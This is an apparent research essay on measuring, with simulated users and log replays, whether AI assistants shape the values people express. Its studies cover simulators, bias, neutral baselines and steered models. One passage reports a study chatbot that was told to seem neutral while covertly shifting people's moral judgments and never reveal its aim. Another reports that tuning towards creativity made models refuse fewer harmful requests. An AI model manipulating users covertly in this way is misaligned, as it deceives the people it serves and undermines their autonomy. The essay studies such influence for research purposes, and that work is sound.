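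The problem for values is that whoever writes the condition attached to each message decides the result in advance. If the woman is scripted to make her statement "when the assistant asks about her father", she will never make it to a neutral assistant that doesn't ask, and the test will find dependence. If the condition is "when she starts to weigh up the offer", she will make it to nearly every assistant, and the test will find persistence. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their design gives limited coverage of ambiguous, open-ended tasks, and deciding whether to move away from one's father is surely one of those.

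The remaining option is for the simulator to generate new messages. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) includes a prompt for imitating WildChat users that contains the chat so far, a description of the user's style and a summary of what the user wanted from the conversation. A values test would have to leave out the summary, which draws on later turns and so risks look-ahead bias.

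Generated messages vary, and they should. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Speaks Louder*, point out that the same conversation can have several plausible next messages. They separate what a message does from how the user words it:

P( message | conversation ) = Σ P( move | conversation ) × P( message | conversation, move )

The sum runs over six kinds of move: starting a new goal, amending the current one, supplying information, correcting the assistant, setting a role or tone, and accepting or closing. In a test on real chats from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, GPT-4o simulated the user, given the conversation and a profile of that user. It made the same kind of move as the real user in only 51% of turns. Some of the mismatches will be mistakes, but others will be moves the user could easily have made.

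The formula also separates two ways an assistant can affect a value statement. The assistant can change which move the user makes, for example by asking a question that calls for information about her father. It can also change what she says when she makes a given move. Wang and colleagues trained a simulator to make whichever move the researcher requests, and it did so in 86.6% of turns. Researchers could impose the same sequence of moves with both assistants and see how much the user's value statements still depended on the assistant. Any dependence that disappeared would have come from the assistant's effect on which moves she made.

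### How *SWE-WhatIf* replays a session

*SWE-WhatIf* is the most developed system that generates new replies from a recording. Language-model agents first draft, review and revise an intent model of the user. An intent is an outcome or a piece of information that the user wanted. Each intent has criteria for satisfying it, and can also have conditions, which describe what led the user to raise it or would lead them to drop it.

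In one recording, a user asked for a small change to a command-line tool so that it would print its help text when someone left out a required option. The user also asked for the change to be kept on a separate branch of the code, and then asked for a review. The review suggested adding a hint to explain why the help text appears, and the user asked for one if it was a small job. The intent model contains these four requests, but the simulated user should ask for the hint only if a review suggests it first. In one replay, the new agent's review didn't suggest a hint, and the simulated user never asked for one. In another replay with the same agent, the review did suggest it, and the simulated user asked for it in the next message. The request for a hint therefore depends on the agent, by the definition in the previous section.

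During a replay, each intent is blocked until its conditions hold, then open, then raised once the simulated user has expressed it. It becomes satisfied when the agent meets all its criteria, dropped if it no longer applies, or abandoned if the agent stops making progress on it. After each agent turn, a language model judges the relevant criteria and conditions, code updates each intent's state, and a language model writes the simulated user's next message. A style profile keeps the message close to the real user's usual length, punctuation and politeness.

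The study compared this simulator with others on 89 sessions in three tests. In the replication test, each simulator read a recorded conversation up to one of the user's replies and wrote its own version of that reply. A language model rated how similar it was to the real reply in content and style from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the average to 0–100. The robustness test repeated this after a model paraphrased the recordings and merged some of the messages.

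In the adaptation test, the researchers replayed each session with two versions of an agent. They told one to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and the other to avoid them. They scored each replay by the share of the user's goals that the agent met, adjusted for how many messages the simulated user had to send. If the simulated user responds to the agent's behavior, the version that avoids those actions should score higher. The researchers calculated how often it did, with 50% meaning no difference.

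The table gives results for three of the simulators. The last two columns show the share of replays with at least one passive turn and the share with at least one extra request. A turn is passive when the simulator lets the agent carry on where the real user stepped in, and a request is extra when the simulator asks for work that the real user never requested.

| Source of the user's turns | Similarity, one reply | Similarity, three replies | Win rate in adaptation test | Passive turn | Extra request |
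|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list of goals | 26.3 | 24.8 | 55.1% | 1.7% | 64.0% |
| Conditional script | 51.3 | 40.4 | 55.6% | 96.1% | 44.9% |
| Intent model | 53.2 | 44.9 | 66.3% | 5.6% | 52.2% |

The intent model's lead on single replies is small, and nearly all of it comes from style. On content alone, it scored 49.5 and the script scored 49.0. A score of 53.2 corresponds to an average rating of only about 3.1 out of 5. On the rewritten sessions, the two scored nearly the same, at 45.1 and 44.7.

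The adaptation result matters more for a values test because it concerns a changed assistant. With the intent model, the agent that avoided the actions won 52 tasks and lost 23, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. With the script, the difference could easily have been due to chance. The scripted user usually had no recorded message that suited the new situation, so it accepted the agent's actions or told the agent to continue. A simulated woman who only wrote "OK, go on" to the neutral assistant would never state her value, and the test would wrongly indicate dependence.

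Even so, the 66.3% result shows only that the simulator tends to react in the right direction to two rather extreme agents. The test can't show whether the reaction was the right size, because nobody knows what the real users would have written to either agent. A simulator that overreacts to every assistant will exaggerate dependence.

Sixteen people also read replays of their own sessions. They marked 49% of the simulated messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Three said their simulated selves kept insisting on something after they themselves would have let it go, which would look like persistence in a values test.

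### Adapting the system to values

*SWE-WhatIf* builds the user model from the whole recording, so the woman's preference for family would become one of her intents, with a condition that determines when she expresses it, as in a script. The biggest change for a values test would be to build the model from her opening turns alone. But the conditions are learned from how the user reacted to the agent, and her first message alone contains no reactions.

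The simulated user would also need to be able to change its mind. In *SWE-WhatIf*, it asks only for things the real user asked for, and it ignores anything new that the recording gives no evidence about. These rules stop the simulator from inventing requests, but in a study of values they would rule out the possibility being tested, that an assistant leads someone to a view they didn't have. Users' wants were also quite stable in the coding sessions. Only 6 of the 491 intents in the 89 recordings had a condition under which the user would drop them.

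*SWE-WhatIf* also assumes that users accept any result they don't object to. That assumption is tolerable for a bug fix, but the woman may not have agreed that her father should decide the matter, even though she didn't object to three questions about him.

Researchers would also have to change how they judge a simulator's quality. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a beginner who wants to start a YouTube channel. In the logged conversation, the user accepts the suggestion "Alternate History and Future Worlds". In the replay, a different agent offers other ideas, and the simulated user picks "Digital Mysteries and Internet Systems Explained". The replay gets the highest score for consistency on two older measures. Zhou and colleagues' measure, designed to detect changed goals, classifies it as major drift.

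Researchers have good reason to keep a simulated user on the original topic, because agents are hard to compare if they end up doing different jobs. But in the logged conversation, the real user had replied "I like that idea", so the original topic seems to have come from the agent too. A user who picks from whatever the agent offers should pick differently when the offers change. A values test is meant to find such choices, but researchers who selected simulators by a drift score would tend to reject the simulators that show them.

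### Replaying one message at a time

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* describes its researchers' attempt to simulate whole conversations, an approach they abandoned for their main causal test. They had studied people who solved Connect Four and Othello puzzles with an AI assistant. To get more conversations to analyse, they had language models play the participants, which produced 270 conversations and 1,347 user turns. Adding real messages to the prompts as examples raised a measure of stylistic similarity from 0.88 to 0.97.

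The simulated players still affected the assistant differently than real people did. The odds that the assistant simply told players the best move fell by more than half when real people thought aloud, but more than doubled when simulated players did. The researchers suggest that the simulated players named specific squares more often and put several kinds of remark into one message. In a values test, a simulator could likewise sound almost exactly like the real users and still lead the assistant to respond differently.

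The researchers then replayed single messages. They kept the real conversation up to one of the participant's messages, changed one feature of that message, and compared the assistant's replies to the two versions. For example, they rewrote "Would a7 be a good move now?" as "What would be a good move now?" Such rewrites raised the share of replies that named the best move from 46% to 94%. With three other assistants, the increase ranged from 18 to 55 percentage points.

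This measures the user's effect on the assistant, but a values test needs to measure the assistant's effect on the user. Researchers could keep the woman's conversation through the assistant's first reply and have the simulator write her next message twice, once with the question about her father left in and once with it deleted. Errors would have less chance to build up than in a full replay. In *SWE-WhatIf*, the simulated user's similarity to the real user fell from 53.2 for one reply to 44.9 for three in a row, even with the agent's recorded turns kept in place.

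The reversed version has two weaknesses. Its outcome would come from the simulated user, whereas the outcome in the puzzle study came from a real assistant. The short design would also miss any influence that accumulates. Three replies about family might change the woman's answer even if no single reply would, so finding no effect when testing each reply separately wouldn't show that the assistant had no influence.

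### Recognising the statement

People can't realistically read 300 replays for every value statement, so a language model would have to decide whether the statement appears. Ideally, this classifier should not know which assistant took part, or it may find what the researchers expect. Hiding the assistant's replies would achieve this, but some value statements make no sense without them. If the assistant asks "So being near your father matters more than the salary?" and the simulated woman writes "Yes, I suppose so", only the assistant's words state the value.

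In the puzzle study, a panel of language models labelled the purpose of each message, and the researchers compared its labels with a person's. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance level, 1 for perfect), was 0.94 for direct requests for a solution but only 0.62 for thinking aloud. Recognising an implied value is probably closer in difficulty to recognising thinking aloud.

The classifier's errors change the result in a predictable way. Its sensitivity is the share of replays containing the statement that it correctly identifies. Its specificity is the share of replays without the statement that it correctly rejects. The measured recurrence rate combines the statements it finds with its false alarms:

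measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose that sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.95. The true rates in the job-offer example are 0.60 with the original assistant and 0.24 with the neutral one. The measured rates are then:

0.90 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.560

0.90 × 0.24 + 0.05 × 0.76 = 0.254

Measured dependence is 0.306, although the true value is 0.36. The false alarms add the same 0.05 to both rates before everything else shrinks, so the difference always shrinks by the same factor:

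measured dependence = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true dependence = 0.85 × 0.36 = 0.306

The lower bound on the probability of necessity falls too, from 0.60 to about 0.55. Researchers who know the two error rates can recover the true dependence by dividing the measured dependence by 0.85. The correction also increases the margin of error from about 0.13 to 0.15, and by more if the error rates are estimates from a small sample.

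This correction works only if the classifier makes errors at the same rates with both assistants, and it may not. The original assistant's replays talk about the woman's father a lot, so they contain more passages that a classifier could mistake for the value statement. Suppose specificity is 0.90 for those replays and 0.95 for the neutral ones, and the true recurrence rate is 0.24 with both. The measured rates are then 0.292 and 0.254, an apparent dependence of 0.038 where none exists. Across thousands of logs, an error of that size could be mistaken for a small but real influence on users' values. To prevent this, researchers would need human labels for a sample of each assistant's replays, and would have to correct each measured rate using that assistant's error rates.

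## Choosing the assistants to compare, and whether any is neutral

Dependence is the difference between two recurrence rates, so it changes with the comparison assistant. In the job-offer example, the statement about family recurred in 60 of 100 replays with the original assistant and 24 of 100 with the neutral one, which gives a dependence of 0.36. If the researchers had instead used another company's assistant that also often asks about relatives, and the statement had recurred in 52 replays, dependence would be 0.08. Both figures can be right, because the first compares the original assistant with one meant to stay out of the decision, and the second compares it with one the woman might easily have used instead.

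An experiment with real people shows how much this choice can matter. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) had 83 people discuss a topic with a chatbot that opposed their view, reinforced it or was balanced. With the opposing chatbot, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 33% for the reinforcing one and 31% for the balanced one. The reinforcing chatbot therefore differed by 2 percentage points from the balanced one and by 26 from the opposing one, though with groups this small, the 26 points could still be chance. Nearly a third of people changed their minds even with the balanced chatbot, and the figures can't show how many would have done so without a chatbot, because everyone talked to one.

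### What each comparison isolates

The obvious candidate for a neutral assistant is a non-directive one, told to help people think without giving advice or naming values, though it still has to choose what to bring up. If the statement recurs less often with it, the original assistant's advice, or its choice of what to bring up, probably contributed.

An assistant that only asks open questions makes no claims from which the woman could adopt a value. But "What matters most to you here?" is practically a request for a value statement. The recurrence rate would show how often she names family when asked for a value, which is useful because she may have held that value in the logged conversation and needed a question to draw it out. The questions would have to come from a fixed list, since an open question can still bring up family, such as one about how she'd feel living further from her father.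 Asking may also have its own effect. *Deflecting the Value Compass* cites earlier research in which asking people to reflect on their values changed the priorities they reported.

Fixed text is the same whatever the user writes, so it can't respond to hints. Comparing it with the original assistant therefore captures everything the original did in response to this woman, including noticing that she had mentioned her father. But several fixed messages in a row soon stop making sense as replies. If the simulated woman asks about rents and gets a paragraph about pensions, she may spend her next message complaining.

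A panel of other companies' models is more realistic, because those are the assistants the user could have chosen. It shows what is peculiar to the original assistant, which would help a company that suspected its model emphasized family more than other models do. It can't reveal any influence that all the models share.

Researchers could also tune two assistants towards opposite values, for example one towards staying close to family and one towards getting ahead at work. If the statement recurred equally often with both, that would be fairly strong evidence of persistence, because it would have recurred even with an assistant tuned towards the opposite value. If it recurred in 71 replays with one and 15 with the other, the simulated woman would be easy to influence. That still wouldn't show how much the original assistant influenced her, because it may not have pushed her towards either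 value.

### A non-directive assistant that moved people

*Deflecting the Value Compass* tested non-directive assistants on 200 US adults. Participants wrote advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit and completed part of a values questionnaire after each. In one dilemma, much like the job offer, the poster had to choose between a better-paid, more senior job in another city and staying with a partner in a city they both liked.

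Participants had no AI for the first and third dilemmas. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned 50 people each to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and gave the other 50 a fixed text. They gave all three models the same prompt, with instructions to act as a thinking partner and not to advocate values, recommend an action or settle the dilemma. Every chat opened with the same message asking what was worth weighing, so that participants couldn't begin by revealing a preference for the model to agree with. Participants then wrote freely and could move on after five messages or ten minutes. To produce the fixed text, the researchers had the three models restate the considerations already in the dilemma, then merged the results. The text was about 350 words and appeared in the same interface.

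The questionnaire describes people who care about various things, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much each description resembles them. It follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. The researchers compared two halves of the circle. Personal focus combines openness to change with self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. Social focus combines conservation, such as security and tradition, with self-transcendence, which means concern for others. They subtracted each person's average rating from their scores, because someone who gives everything a 5 has no stronger priorities than someone who gives everything a 3. Then they calculated:

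personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

The weights are the numbers of questions. A score of zero means equal weight on both halves. All four groups started below zero, which is the social side.

Each assistant's effect is the change in its users' average score from the first dilemma to the second, minus the change in the fixed-text group. The last column below is the effect divided by 0.837, the standard deviation of all participants' starting scores.

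| Assistant | Shift towards personal focus | In standard deviations (d) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Most of the shift came from self-enhancement. People rated getting ahead as more like them but didn't rate concern for others much lower. After the third dilemma, the differences from the fixed-text group ranged from −0.06 to 0.08, and none was statistically significant.

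These are moderate effects for a short chat with an assistant instructed not to push anyone. The study doesn't show whether the conversation itself was responsible. People who chatted spent 12 to 14 minutes on the second dilemma, while those who read the text spent about 9, so some of the shift may come from thinking about the problem for longer. No group faced the second dilemma without AI-written text, so the fixed text may also have had an effect. The participants were advising strangers, and the researchers say they can't tell whether the effect would be larger for people with something at stake.

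Still, the result complicates a values test, because a non-directive assistant has effects of its own. A dependence of 0.36 relative to one is a difference between two assistants that may both affect what people say.

The other difficulty is that all three assistants moved people in the same direction. On Schwartz's circle, the three shifts pointed within about 10 degrees of one another, although each direction is uncertain by roughly 20 degrees either way. It is less clear whether the shifts were similar in size, because the study could reliably detect only differences between assistants of about 0.37 or more, which is nearly as large as the shifts themselves.

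Replay can't detect a shift that every assistant produces. Suppose the woman wrote that her career should come first, and that she would say so in 15 of 100 runs after reading a fixed text but in 35 of 100 after talking to any of the three assistants. Swapping assistants would give a dependence of zero and a recurrence rate of 0.35. Researchers would conclude that the value was hers, although 0.20 of the 0.35 would come from talking to an assistant at all.

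The background rate would correct some of this. If the assistants moved other users just as much, say from 5 runs in 100 to 25, the woman's lead over them would stay at 0.10, and the researchers would wrongly attribute the shared shift to the subject of job offers rather than to her. The correction fails if the assistants' influence depends on what each user wrote. In the experiment, participants' advice resembled their own chat more than someone else's chat with the same model about the same dilemma, so some of what they took from the assistants was specific to them.

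A shared push towards getting ahead would instead lower the recurrence rate of a statement about family with every assistant. A value that the woman did hold might then hardly appear in any of the replays.

### The neutral chats that changed nothing

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this, because its neutral chats produced no change. In the study, 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9, including a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. After rating each act, they had a five-minute chat and rated it again. About two weeks later, 47 of them rated all the acts once more.

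For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the person had started above 5 and for strictness if they had started below. Among the 26 people who had ratings both above and below 5 and completed the follow-up, the low ratings rose from an average of 3.19 to 4.44, and were at 4.67 two weeks later. The high ratings fell from 7.49 to 7.10, and were at 6.97 two weeks later. For the other four acts, the ratings averaged 5.40 both before and after the chat, and 5.37 at the follow-up.

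But those four control chats weren't about the acts. For example, people rated the manager, talked about whether they preferred cats or dogs, then rated the manager again. The lack of change shows that five minutes with a friendly chatbot, plus a second rating, doesn't shift moral judgments by itself. The control chats didn't test what would happen if a neutral assistant discussed the manager with them, which is much closer to what *Deflecting the Value Compass* tested. The results are compatible, since chatting about something else had no effect on average and chatting about the dilemma did, even when the assistant wasn't told to persuade.

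The studies also differ in how long their effects lasted, perhaps because of their designs. Teng and colleagues asked people about the same acts two weeks later, whereas participants in the other study had moved on to a new dilemma. A person could keep a new opinion about the manager while their general priorities returned to what they were before. The evidence that the leniency lasted is also weaker than the evidence that it appeared, because control ratings that had started above 5 also fell over the two weeks. But even a temporary shift matters for replay, because the woman makes her statement during the conversation, when such a shift would be strongest.

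A chat about cats can't serve as the comparison in a replay, because the woman has asked about a job. The other half of the experiment shows that an assistant can sound neutral while following instructions to change people's minds. The prompt for the persuading chatbot also described it as having a neutral position, and told it to stay respectful and never reveal which way it was pushing. Participants found it about as likable and convincing as the chatbot that talked about pets.

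### What a neutral assistant would have to be

"Neutral" can mean several things, such as making no recommendation, as the three thinking partners were told to do, or giving each consideration equal space. Equal space requires someone to decide what counts as a consideration. If the assistant gives one sentence each to salary, rent, pension, commute, promotion and family, family gets a sixth of the reply, but it gets half if the assistant lists only money and family.

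For a values test, the most relevant meaning of "neutral" is that the assistant doesn't change users' value statements. Testing this requires a baseline for comparison, but a conversation needs replies, and any reply gives the user something to think about. Researchers could have the simulated woman write down her thoughts with no assistant, but that is a different activity from a conversation, and the difference alone might lead her to state more or fewer values. So an assistant that is neutral about every value probably doesn't exist, and it isn't clear what evidence would show that one did.

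Reading an assistant's replies won't settle whether it is neutral either, because people tend to overlook the values they expect from every assistant. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, had a language model label the values in assistants' responses, then asked people to check the labels. At least one of three annotators agreed with the label in 99% of the responses labelled with violence, but in only 38% of those labelled with empathy. The researchers attribute the low figure to empathy being a default for language models. Someone checking a comparison assistant's replies for bias could easily miss a default in the same way.

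Researchers can test for a more limited kind of neutrality. They could start replays from many users' opening messages about job offers and check whether the assistant makes statements about family more or less common than several other assistants do. An assistant near the middle would be a reasonable comparison for that value and subject. It might still make people more cautious about money, and if all the assistants share a bias, the one in the middle has it too.

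### Tuning assistants towards opposite values

Researchers don't need a neutral assistant if they deliberately tune the assistants they compare, because they then choose the direction of each bias. They can set the bias with a prompt, by training the model further, or by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

Arora and colleagues compared prompting and training as ways to make models express 15 values, using eight open models from three families. They had the models write about 212 political issues and counted how often the intended value appeared. The instruction-following version of Mistral's model expressed it in 2.8% of responses before any tuning, 4.5% after training, 42.9% with a prompt and 48.8% with both. For models that already follow instructions, then, prompting had a much larger effect than training.

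Tuning towards one value also changed others. Models tuned towards justice expressed more fairness, and those tuned towards creativity expressed more innovation. Tuning towards any of the 15 values, including deception and violence, made the models more empathetic and validating towards users. Tuning towards creativity also made them refuse fewer harmful requests. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests hardly changed, so these effects would not have been visible in standard tests of ability.

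This matters because an assistant tuned towards career success may also tell the woman that her feelings make sense. She may then say more about her feelings, and her father might come up for that reason. Researchers who compared this assistant only with an untuned one couldn't separate the effect of the career tuning from the effect of the validation. Comparing two tuned assistants is better, since any extra validation they share should mostly cancel out. Some difference will remain, because the amount of validation varied between values. Among the tuned versions of Mistral's instruction-following model, for example, the one tuned towards open-mindedness expressed the most empathy.

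An assistant's tuning also has to last through the conversation. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model vs. User*, using ten-turn conversations between a simulated user and each of three open models. They steered the model towards one value in a pair, such as self-direction and security, while the user pushed towards the same value or the opposite one. After each reply, they estimated the balance between the two values from the model's internal activations.

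Without steering, all three models favoured self-direction over security, and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) over power. When the assistant and the user pushed in opposite directions, the side that matched the model's own preference won in 39 of 48 cases. It made little difference whether that side was the assistant or the user.

Some of the steering also faded quickly. In one condition, a prompt told the assistants to favour self-direction while the user pushed for security. Qwen3-14B scored 2.10 in favour of self-direction in its first reply but only 0.1 to 0.4 from the second turn onwards. The score of the larger Llama-3.1-70B fell gradually from 1.13 to 0.40 over the ten turns, and that of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B stayed roughly level. Steering the models by altering their activations directly reverted less, but in some directions they began to repeat themselves endlessly.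 When the researchers altered Llama-3.1-8B's activations to steer it towards security, at the lowest strength that had a clear effect, its coherence fell from about 93 out of 100 to under 30.

For the job offer, the woman has read three replies before she makes her statement, and by then a prompt may have lost much of its effect. Opposite prompts given to the same model may also have unequal effects, because one agrees with the model's own preference and the other opposes it. There would then be no particular reason to treat the midpoint between the two assistants' recurrence rates as neutral. And since the models also followed the user without any steering, a tuned assistant's later replies partly reflect what the simulated woman has written.

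These were fairly small open models, and nobody has checked the activation measure against human judgment, so the rate of fading may not carry over to current commercial assistants. Researchers can easily check this by scoring the values in each of a tuned assistant's replies separately, and can discard a pair whose difference disappears by the third reply.

Tuning an assistant against a user's value can also strengthen that value. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people decided on changes to US defence spending while talking to a neutral chatbot or one of two that framed the issue around particular values. The framed chatbots changed people's choices relative to the neutral one, but some people whose values conflicted with the frame became more attached to their original preference. In a replay,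 the woman might insist on family because the assistant keeps praising the promotion. A high recurrence rate with an opposed assistant would then be partly a reaction to the opposition.

### Differences between models and languages

Commercial assistants differ in the values they express, even when nobody tunes them for an experiment. Anthropic's comparison of three Claude models reduced hundreds of value labels to four scales, such as warmth against rigour and deference against caution. On average, Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 was 0.24 towards caution, a gap of 0.38. Conversations with either model vary far more than the averages do, so if the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation only about 61% of the time.

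Replacing one Claude model with another would therefore often be a small change, so it would not be surprising to find that the values depend little on which model is used. An assistant's average profile is also not enough to decide whether it is a good comparison. The four scales account for 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed, and they mostly describe how it helps people, such as whether it answers briefly or in depth. Two models could score the same on all four and still respond quite differently from each other in conversations about a father or a salary.

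The values an assistant expresses can also depend on the language. Anthropic found that Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian, after adjusting for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. A replay should therefore stay in the language of the log, and researchers should check the comparison assistant in that language. Translating Hindi conversations into English to make them easier to label would change the values the assistant expresses.

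### Running several comparisons

Each comparison answers a different question, so the most defensible design uses several and reports them separately. The table shows what this might look like for the job offer, using invented counts. Each set has 100 replays, and the statement recurs in 60 of the replays with the original assistant.

| Comparison assistant | Her opening | Other users' openings | Dependence |
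|---|---|---|---|
| Non-directive | 24 | 6 | 0.36 |
| Fixed text | 20 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Fixed list of open questions | 48 | 15 | 0.12 |
| Company B's model | 52 | 20 | 0.08 |
| Company C's model | 45 | 14 | 0.15 |
| Tuned towards career | 15 | 3 | 0.45 |
| Tuned towards family | 71 | 50 | −0.11 |

The simulated woman makes the statement much less often with the non-directive assistant or the fixed text than with the original assistant. But she makes it nearly as often with the other companies' models, so the original isn't unusual among the assistants she might have used. When asked open questions, she makes the statement in 48 replays, compared with 15 for other users. That suggests the original assistant was largely drawing out something connected with her opening, although the simulator could also just mention the father whenever someone asks it for a value.

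The margin of error on each dependence is about 0.13, so the figures for the open questions, Company B and the family-tuned assistant could all be due to chance. Averaging the seven figures would give 0.21, which doesn't answer any of the questions, and adding another model like Company B's would lower it. Researchers should also name their main comparison before they run anything. Otherwise, they could report only Company B to make an assistant look harmless, or only the career-tuned assistant to make it look harmful.

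The full design is more expensive because it needs 15 sets of replays. With three simulated messages in each replay, that makes 4,500 messages for one value statement, compared with 900 for the basic test. Researchers with less money could drop the second company's model and the fixed text before the tuned pair, which is also a check on whether the test can detect influence at all. In the table, the family-tuned assistant produces the statement in 50 of 100 replays from other users' openings, while the career-tuned one produces it in 3. If both had produced it in 6, the most likely explanation would be that the tuning had failed or that the simulated users weren't responding to the assistant.

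## How a simulated user can give a false causal answer

Even if the simulated woman's messages were indistinguishable from a real person's, the test could still misjudge how much her value statement depends on the assistant. One possible cause is look-ahead bias, in which information from later in the log carries the original assistant's influence into every replay. This usually makes the statement look more persistent than it is. Another possible cause is user drift, which often makes the statement look more dependent on the assistant than it is. Imitating people better fixes neither error and may make drift worse.

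### Labels taken from the whole conversation

Many simulators, like the one in *SWE-WhatIf*, rely on a label or description of the user drawn from the whole logged conversation. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) studied simulators trained to predict each user message from such a label and the conversation so far. Suppose a label describes a user as "easily frustrated", but she got angry because the original assistant kept giving her useless answers. The label then reflects the assistant's behavior as much as her temperament, and a simulator given that label will write angry messages even to an assistant that answers perfectly.

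Their main theorem gives the ratio of how often the simulator produces a particular conversation to how often that conversation would really happen. For a given label, this ratio is the product of one factor per turn. Each factor is the label's probability just before the assistant replies, divided by its probability just after, with both probabilities taken from conversations with the original assistant. If the reply doesn't change the label's probability, the factor is 1 and that turn adds no error. Otherwise the errors from successive turns multiply.

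In the paper's example, a shopper makes a vague request and the assistant recommends one of two items. Shoppers buy the better item 80% of the time and the worse one 20% of the time. The original assistant recommended each equally often, so half of the logged conversations are labeled "purchase". A new assistant always recommends the better item, and real shoppers would buy it 80% of the time. But the researchers still give half of their simulated shoppers the label "purchase", and only those shoppers buy, so the simulated success rate stays at 50%. In the theorem's terms, recommending the better item raises the label's probability from 0.5 to 0.8, so the factor is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The simulated rate would also be 50% for an assistant that always recommended the worse item, although the true rate would be 20%.

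For values, the corresponding label would be "puts family first". Suppose researchers label many logs like the woman's and find that 60% of the users got this label with the original assistant. If they give the label to 60% of their simulated users and replay the conversations with the neutral assistant, about 60% will make the statement, even if only 24% of real users would. The measured dependence will then be about zero instead of 0.36.

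The problem is worse when replaying one woman's conversation, because every run uses her own label. The statement might then recur in 92 of 100 replays with the original assistant and 90 with the neutral one. Neither control from the basic test would reveal the problem. The replays with the original assistant would suggest that the simulator works well, and the other users' openings, run with their own profiles, might produce the statement only 6 times. The researchers would confidently conclude that the value was hers. They could check by giving her profile to a simulator that starts from the opening of someone who never mentioned family. If the statement still recurred in 88 replays, the profile would be producing it.

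The theorem is about trained simulators, but prompting a general-purpose model with a profile doesn't avoid the problem. Tennenholtz and colleagues had a language model rate how well messages matched profiles of WildChat users' thinking and habits, which were drawn from those users' own conversations. Real users scored 0.72, while prompted simulators scored 0.90. The gap was wider when a model from another company was the judge, with scores of 0.58 and 0.86. A simulator told that its user "puts family first" will probably act that way more consistently than the real person does.

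Labels can also make simulated users say things too early. In one of the paper's shopping conversations, a real person asked for a fashionable pair of winter boots, then asked for something shorter after seeing over-the-knee boots. The simulator with a whole-conversation label asked in its first message for black, waterproof, mid-calf boots under $150, for heavy snow. The real shopper may not have thought about height until the assistant showed her boots that were too tall. In the job-offer conversation, the simulated woman might likewise say in her second message what the real woman didn't write until her fourth.

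### Why the error grows with each turn

Tennenholtz and colleagues also prove that correcting for the wrong assistant gets harder as conversations get longer. In their example, users open with request A or request B equally often. With the original assistant, all of the A conversations and half of the B ones succeed. With a stricter new assistant, half of the A conversations and a tenth of the B ones succeed. Request A therefore opens two thirds of the successful conversations with the original assistant, but five sixths with the new one.

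A simulator told that the conversation will succeed opens with A two thirds of the time, because it learned from the original assistant's logs. Researchers could compensate by giving more weight to the conversations it produces too rarely. Each A conversation would get a weight of (5/6)/(2/3) = 1.25, and each B conversation (1/6)/(1/3) = 0.5. The average weight is 1 and the variance is 0.125.

The simulator makes a similar error with every later message, and the weights multiply. If each turn contributes a variance of at least η, the variance after T turns is at least:

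(1 + η)^T − 1

With η = 0.125, that is 0.42 after three turns and 2.2 after ten. A few conversations then carry most of the weight.

The researchers measured these weights on conversations with shopping assistants. They had recordings of real people using both the assistants in the training data and four others, so they could estimate how probable each label was with each group of assistants. For the standard simulator, the variance of the weights rose from 0.24 after two turns to 5.14 after five. Under a common rule of thumb, which divides the number of conversations by one plus this variance, 100 two-turn conversations would count as about 81 unweighted ones, and 100 five-turn conversations as only about 16.

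Researchers who don't weight their replays won't see this loss of precision, but they will get the wrong answer. They may also notice odd behaviour, as the variance in the simulated shoppers' total word counts was 1.8 times the human figure after two turns and 7.2 times after six or more. The second estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 16.3.

### Three remedies for look-ahead bias

The simplest remedy is to describe users only by what was fixed before the conversation, such as their age or what they wanted when they started. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that this removes the bias, but the profiles in their own experiments included later information, because a language model filled them in after reading whole conversations. Two of the entries were how rigid the user's thinking was and whether the user or the assistant took the lead. The model judged both from how someone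 behaved with one assistant, even though they sound like lasting traits. If the woman answered three questions about her father without changing the subject, her profile might say that she lets the assistant lead. Her simulated version would then follow any assistant, which would exaggerate dependence instead of hiding it.

Another remedy, which a values test needs, is to update the description of the user during the conversation. A language model labels the training data with the user's mood, mental effort and aims at each turn, seeing only the conversation up to that point. The simulator learns to predict this state before it writes each message. *KnowSim* (2026) also distinguishes changing descriptions from fixed ones, comparing its simulator with one whose profile lists what the user knows at the start and never changes.

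Researchers can still choose what kind of user to simulate by setting a starting state and rules for how that state changes. Tennenholtz and colleagues simulated frustrated shoppers this way, in 500 conversations with each of four assistants. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the shopper became frustrated.

| Assistant | Real shoppers | Label "ends frustrated" | Average reactions | Low patience |
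|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry technical expert | 13.4 | 77.4 | 14.8 | 38.6 |
| Empathetic listener | 8.1 | 78.0 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Very terse | 11.9 | 75.6 | 16.6 | 32.4 |
| Enthusiastic rambler | 8.9 | 75.2 | 11.0 | 14.6 |

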